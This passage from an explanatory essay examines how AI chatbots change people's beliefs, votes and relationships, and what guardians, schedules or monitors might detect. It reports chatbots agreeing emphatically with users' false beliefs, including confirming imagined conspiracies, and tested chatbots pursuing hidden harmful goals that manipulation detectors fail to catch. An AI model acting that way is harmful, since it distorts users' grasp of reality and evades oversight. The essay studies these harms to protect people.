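A persuader that wants the saver's money needs a payment, so the bank can wait for one before stepping in. But persuading the saver to distrust doctors, support a particular party or stop seeing a sister may never require an action that a bank or phone can record. When an action does follow, it often comes after most of the harm.

| Harm | Action a guardian could observe | Does it come too late? |
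|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Often none, sometimes a post, petition or donation | Yes, the belief has already changed |
| Changed vote | None, because the ballot is secret | No action to time |
| Emotional dependence | Rising use of one app or contact | Not necessarily, since dependence can build slowly |
| Withdrawal from other people | Fewer calls and messages to friends | Not necessarily, but the cause is unclear |
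| Reinforced delusion | Sometimes a confrontation, a complaint or a broken relationship | Usually |
| Self-harm | Sometimes a message stating an intention | Possibly, and there may be no message |
| Decision carried out months later | A signature, sale or resignation | In time for a hold, but hard to connect with the persuader |
| Decision carried out away from any device | None, as when someone stops taking a medicine | Yes |

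A guardian can recognise a message that states an intention to self-harm much as it recognises a request for money, and respond at once by showing a crisis line or contacting a person the user has chosen. But such a message may never appear, and there is no transaction for a bank or shop to put on hold.

### Changed beliefs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments on how far chatbots can change political opinions, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 issues. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points relative to a control group.

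Giving the models personal details about the user, such as age, politics and initial opinion, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, so hiding the saver's data from a persuader would do little to protect their political views. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals. Training also made a difference. When a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, rose from about 6 points to 9. This matched a much larger version of GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need an expensive model.

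A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer follow-up. In that experiment, AI systems were more persuasive than each of several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

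A single conversation therefore still has a small effect after half a year. The saver's persuader can return to the subject every day, and these experiments don't show whether repetition stops the effect from fading. The effect also fades too slowly to make a payment hold more useful. If more than a third of it is left after a month, most of it will probably still be there after 24 hours.

Changes in moral judgment may fade more slowly, but the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. They describe the effect as growing stronger,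 but the drop from 6.98 to 6.81 was not statistically significant.

The chatbot in that study also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for their result. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing. That is indirect evidence, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

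### Actions as a sign of changed beliefs

People sometimes act publicly on a new political belief, by signing a petition or posting online. A guardian that watched for such actions would often focus on the wrong people.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

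These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, and the samples of 15 and eight versions are small. A more important result for a trigger, from the same experiments, is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures rose mainly among people who already had. A rule triggered by signatures would therefore mostly flag people who had acted on an opinion they already held.

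Public posts are also a poor signal of changed beliefs. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 23.2 points. The share who said they would publicly post in support of it rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical for ethical reasons, but someone watching only for such posts would have missed most of the change in belief.

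### Votes

Chatbots can also shift people's support for political candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate rose by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of that effect remained a month later. People who initially opposed the candidate moved more than supporters did. The effects reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where people may have had weaker prior views.

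Points on this scale measure a person's support for a candidate, not share of the vote. Someone whose support rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly still vote for the opponent. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and real voters hear from both sides. The experiment shows that a short chat can shift preferences, but not how many votes a chatbot could change in a real election.

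A guardian can't put a trigger on a vote, and it shouldn't be able to. The ballot is secret so that no employer, spouse or official can reward or punish people for their choice. A guardian that recorded voting intentions would create the record that secrecy prevents, and whoever controlled the guardian could use it. Changing voters' minds is also the legitimate purpose of a campaign. Even if an AI caused the saver to switch parties, the saver may have had good reasons to switch.

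Actions close to voting, such as donating to a party or registering, have the same problem. A delay triggered by a first political donation would burden newcomers to politics most. Vargiu and Nai instead suggest rules for the persuader, such as disclosing that it is an AI, revealing what its developers trained it to achieve, and limiting political outreach. A regulator can enforce such rules without knowing how anyone voted.

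### Delusions in real conversations

In all of these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in ordinary use. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". These were the potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, to replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, and to lead the user to act against their own values. Software grouped summaries of similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

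Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted, which they later regretted. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

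The user usually proposed the false belief, the AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. In one group of conversations, the AI confirmed over 30 to 50 exchanges that technical glitches and coincidences proved a conspiracy against the user. None of this requires a stranger, a request or a payment. When users did act, they ended relationships, confronted people or prepared public announcements, but by then the belief was established.

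User reports, which online services rely on heavily, would not have helped much. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because users may regret something later without telling the chatbot. But classification errors could also inflate them. If the model wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for about two fifths of the 0.048%. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which still allows many disagreements between "mild" and "moderate". The researchers also studied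 only one company's chatbot and analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see a belief develop over several weeks.

The rated conversations suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

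### Companions, loneliness and withdrawal

It is still unclear whether AI companions make people lonelier, since the OpenAI and MIT trial and other studies of heavy use had different results. The Claude.ai study looked at the people most at risk, examining 3,850 conversations in which users showed moderate or severe dependence on the AI. Most of these users seemed to have some support from other people, but with gaps that the AI filled. In about a quarter of cases, the user had no such support or had rejected it. Some said that therapy had never worked or that their family wouldn't help. Emotionally attached users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner.

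Signs of actual harm were also more common among users with stronger attachment. This doesn't show that attachment caused the harm, because a crisis could lead someone both to become attached to a chatbot and to make decisions they regret. For some of these people, the chatbot may be the only support available at the time, so a guardian that cut it off could make things worse.

Dependence and withdrawal leave traces, such as a rising share of contact with one party. Both tend to develop gradually, so a guardian that misses them in the first month can still help in the third. Regular checks therefore suit them better than an urgent trigger.

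### Decisions carried out later or offline

Suppose the persuader spends the spring convincing the saver that their sister only wants their money, then stops writing. In the autumn the saver visits a solicitor and makes a will leaving everything to a foundation the persuader recommended. No money leaves the account during the saver's lifetime, and the guardian's recent records contain no unusual contact.

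The solicitor can still take a precaution, because a will needs a signature. English law already requires a private meeting before someone guarantees a partner's debts, and a solicitor could see every client alone before changing a will, whatever reason the client gives. Selling a home or granting a power of attorney offers the same opportunity. Nobody can take such a precaution when the saver stops taking a medicine or answering the sister's calls.

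Delay can also disadvantage the persuader, because the effect of a conversation may fade. In the final experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by about 21 pence per person relative to a control conversation, three times the increase that professional fundraisers achieved. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

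That was one short conversation with a stranger about a trivial sum, so it is weak evidence about the influence of a trusted friend. But it suggests that a persuader who wants someone to act months later will usually have to stay in touch until then or get a binding commitment at the start. A guardian can count the continued contacts, and a binding commitment usually requires a signature.

### Measures on a schedule

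If there is no action to trigger a measure, the measure can run on a fixed schedule. The saver and the sister might agree to talk on the first Sunday of every month about any large plans and any new people in the saver's life. Because these talks happen whatever the saver does, a persuader can't prevent them by keeping the saver's actions below a threshold. The persuader can still prepare the saver for the conversation, as scammers prepare customers for questions from a bank, or encourage a quarrel that ends the meetings.

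Scheduled measures burden everyone, so they have to be quick or worthwhile in themselves. Suppose 1,000 people each spend ten minutes a month on such a talk, or 2,000 hours a year in total. If ten of them are under harmful influence and the talks help two, each success takes 1,000 hours. No bank would accept that for a fraud check, but the talks can still be worthwhile because most people would want to talk to their sister anyway.

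A guardian could also schedule a second opinion. Once a month, the saver would name an important belief they had recently formed, and an independent AI would present the case against it. Results from Costello and colleagues are somewhat encouraging: after a chatbot had persuaded people of a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately, and participants learned at the same time that the first chatbot had misled them, which the saver would not be told.

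Routinely arguing against every new belief would mean arguing against true ones too. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, a model without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them, and the sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. Instructing the model to be accurate weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories but left its arguments against them about as strong, lowering belief by 11 points. The second opinion should therefore come from a model with strict instructions to be accurate, even though the guardian doesn't judge what the saver already believes.

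### Limits that are always on

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a limit that doesn't require reading the AI's messages. Their AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second. In one version, they held it to roughly a human debater's length and pace, about 50 words after a pause of about a minute and a half. This lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10, and erased its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

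The limit seems to work by reducing the amount of information people receive. Checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and people rated the arguments weaker. They also felt they had learned less, so the same limit would slow down an honest tutor. Even with the limit, more than two thirds of the persuasive effect remained.

A phone could impose such a limit on every AI conversation by holding back messages that exceed a word allowance. The experiment is an imperfect guide to how well this would work, because the limit depended partly on the AI following instructions to keep to it. A hostile persuader would learn to put its best argument in the first 50 words and could spread the rest over months. Participants also rated the slower AI as more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, which could help a persuader posing as a friend.

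A limit on information may protect people's beliefs more than their actions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Strategies such as helping people plan when and how to act did better on signatures and may need fewer words.

A permanent warning is another option, but it can reduce trust in good advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. It was arguing for the consensus among academic economists and had instructions not to invent evidence, so suspicion made people less receptive to accurate information.

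### Random reviews

Random checks work for payments partly because a persuader can't plan around them, and they also suit long campaigns of persuasion. Suppose the saver lets the sister read each day's chats with a 1 in 20 chance, chosen at random. Over six months she would read about nine days of chats, and the chance that she would read none is about one in 10,000. A persuader would have to look harmless every day to be sure that she saw nothing suspicious.

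The selection doesn't depend on content, but the sister still has to judge what she reads. She may do this better than a weak AI guardian, since she knows whether the saver used to talk about her differently. But nine days of friendly messages might not reveal a change that took six months. The saver also gives up a great deal of privacy, as do any honest friends whose messages the sister reads. A controlling partner could demand the same access.

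A chatbot company can review a random sample of conversations, much as the Claude.ai study did. This is a good way to find out whether a new model reinforces delusions more than the old one, but it protects few individuals directly. At the rate in that study, a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain, on average, fewer than one in which a user had adopted a distorted belief.

### Comparing a person's views over time

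A guardian could instead monitor the saver's beliefs. Each month it would ask the saver to rate statements such as "my sister has my interests at heart" from 0 to 100, and look for large changes. It would compare only the ratings, so it wouldn't need to read the persuader's messages.

Choosing the statements already requires judgment. There are too many possible beliefs to track, so the guardian has to guess which ones a persuader would target. It also has to decide which changes are worrying. If the saver comes to trust the sister less, the cause might be manipulation or the discovery that she had been stealing. The change is the same size in both cases, so the guardian can only distinguish them by knowing the facts.

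The guardian would probably have to read the conversation to link a change to a particular contact. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can do this. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or helpful. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation.

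When existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception were applied to the transcripts, their scores had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The one exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.137. People's beliefs can change a great deal after a subtle conversation and not at all after one full of manipulative tactics.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models each transcript and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Without the person's profile, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. A program that always predicted no change would have been off by almost 16 points, the average amount beliefs moved. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than this baseline. Adding people's demographics and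 personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

The models predicted most accurately when the chatbot had a harmful goal and used personal information, perhaps because its tactics were more obvious. They were least accurate when it used personal information for a helpful goal. Newer models may predict better, and a guardian could ask the saver instead of predicting. The study measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so nobody knows how many of the changes lasted.

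Even perfect predictions would measure influence rather than harm. A guardian can estimate how far a conversation will shift the saver's views without judging whether the argument is sound. But it can't decide whether to intervene from that estimate alone, because good teachers also change people's minds.

### Why good advice looks the same

A saver who learns about index funds from an honest AI tutor may talk to it every evening, trust it more each week, change several beliefs and eventually move a lot of money. A saver who is falling for a fraudulent investment may do the same. A content-independent rule can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in whether the messages are true.

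Large changes in belief may even be a better sign of good advice than of bad. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If a guardian fired on every change that large, and the AI had misled as many people as it had corrected, about 70% of the alarms would be false. If the AI had misled only one person in 20, about 98% would be false. Raising the threshold wouldn't necessarily help, because corrections produced the largest changes more often.

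A guardian also can't delay a change of belief the way a bank can hold a payment for a day. If it warned people whenever they changed their minds, it would favour whatever they believed first. For example, someone leaving an abusive group changes many beliefs quickly and may distrust old friends, and repeated warnings could push them back into the group.

The safest use of a comparison is therefore to show it to the saver without comment. The guardian could show the saver that they rated their trust in their sister at 85 in March and that it is now 30, then ask what changed. That question wouldn't harm an honest friend. Someone with a severe delusion will probably answer that they have finally seen the truth, so the saver might choose someone in advance who will also see the comparison. The questions should leave out politics, and the answers should stay on the saver's device unless the saver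 shares them.
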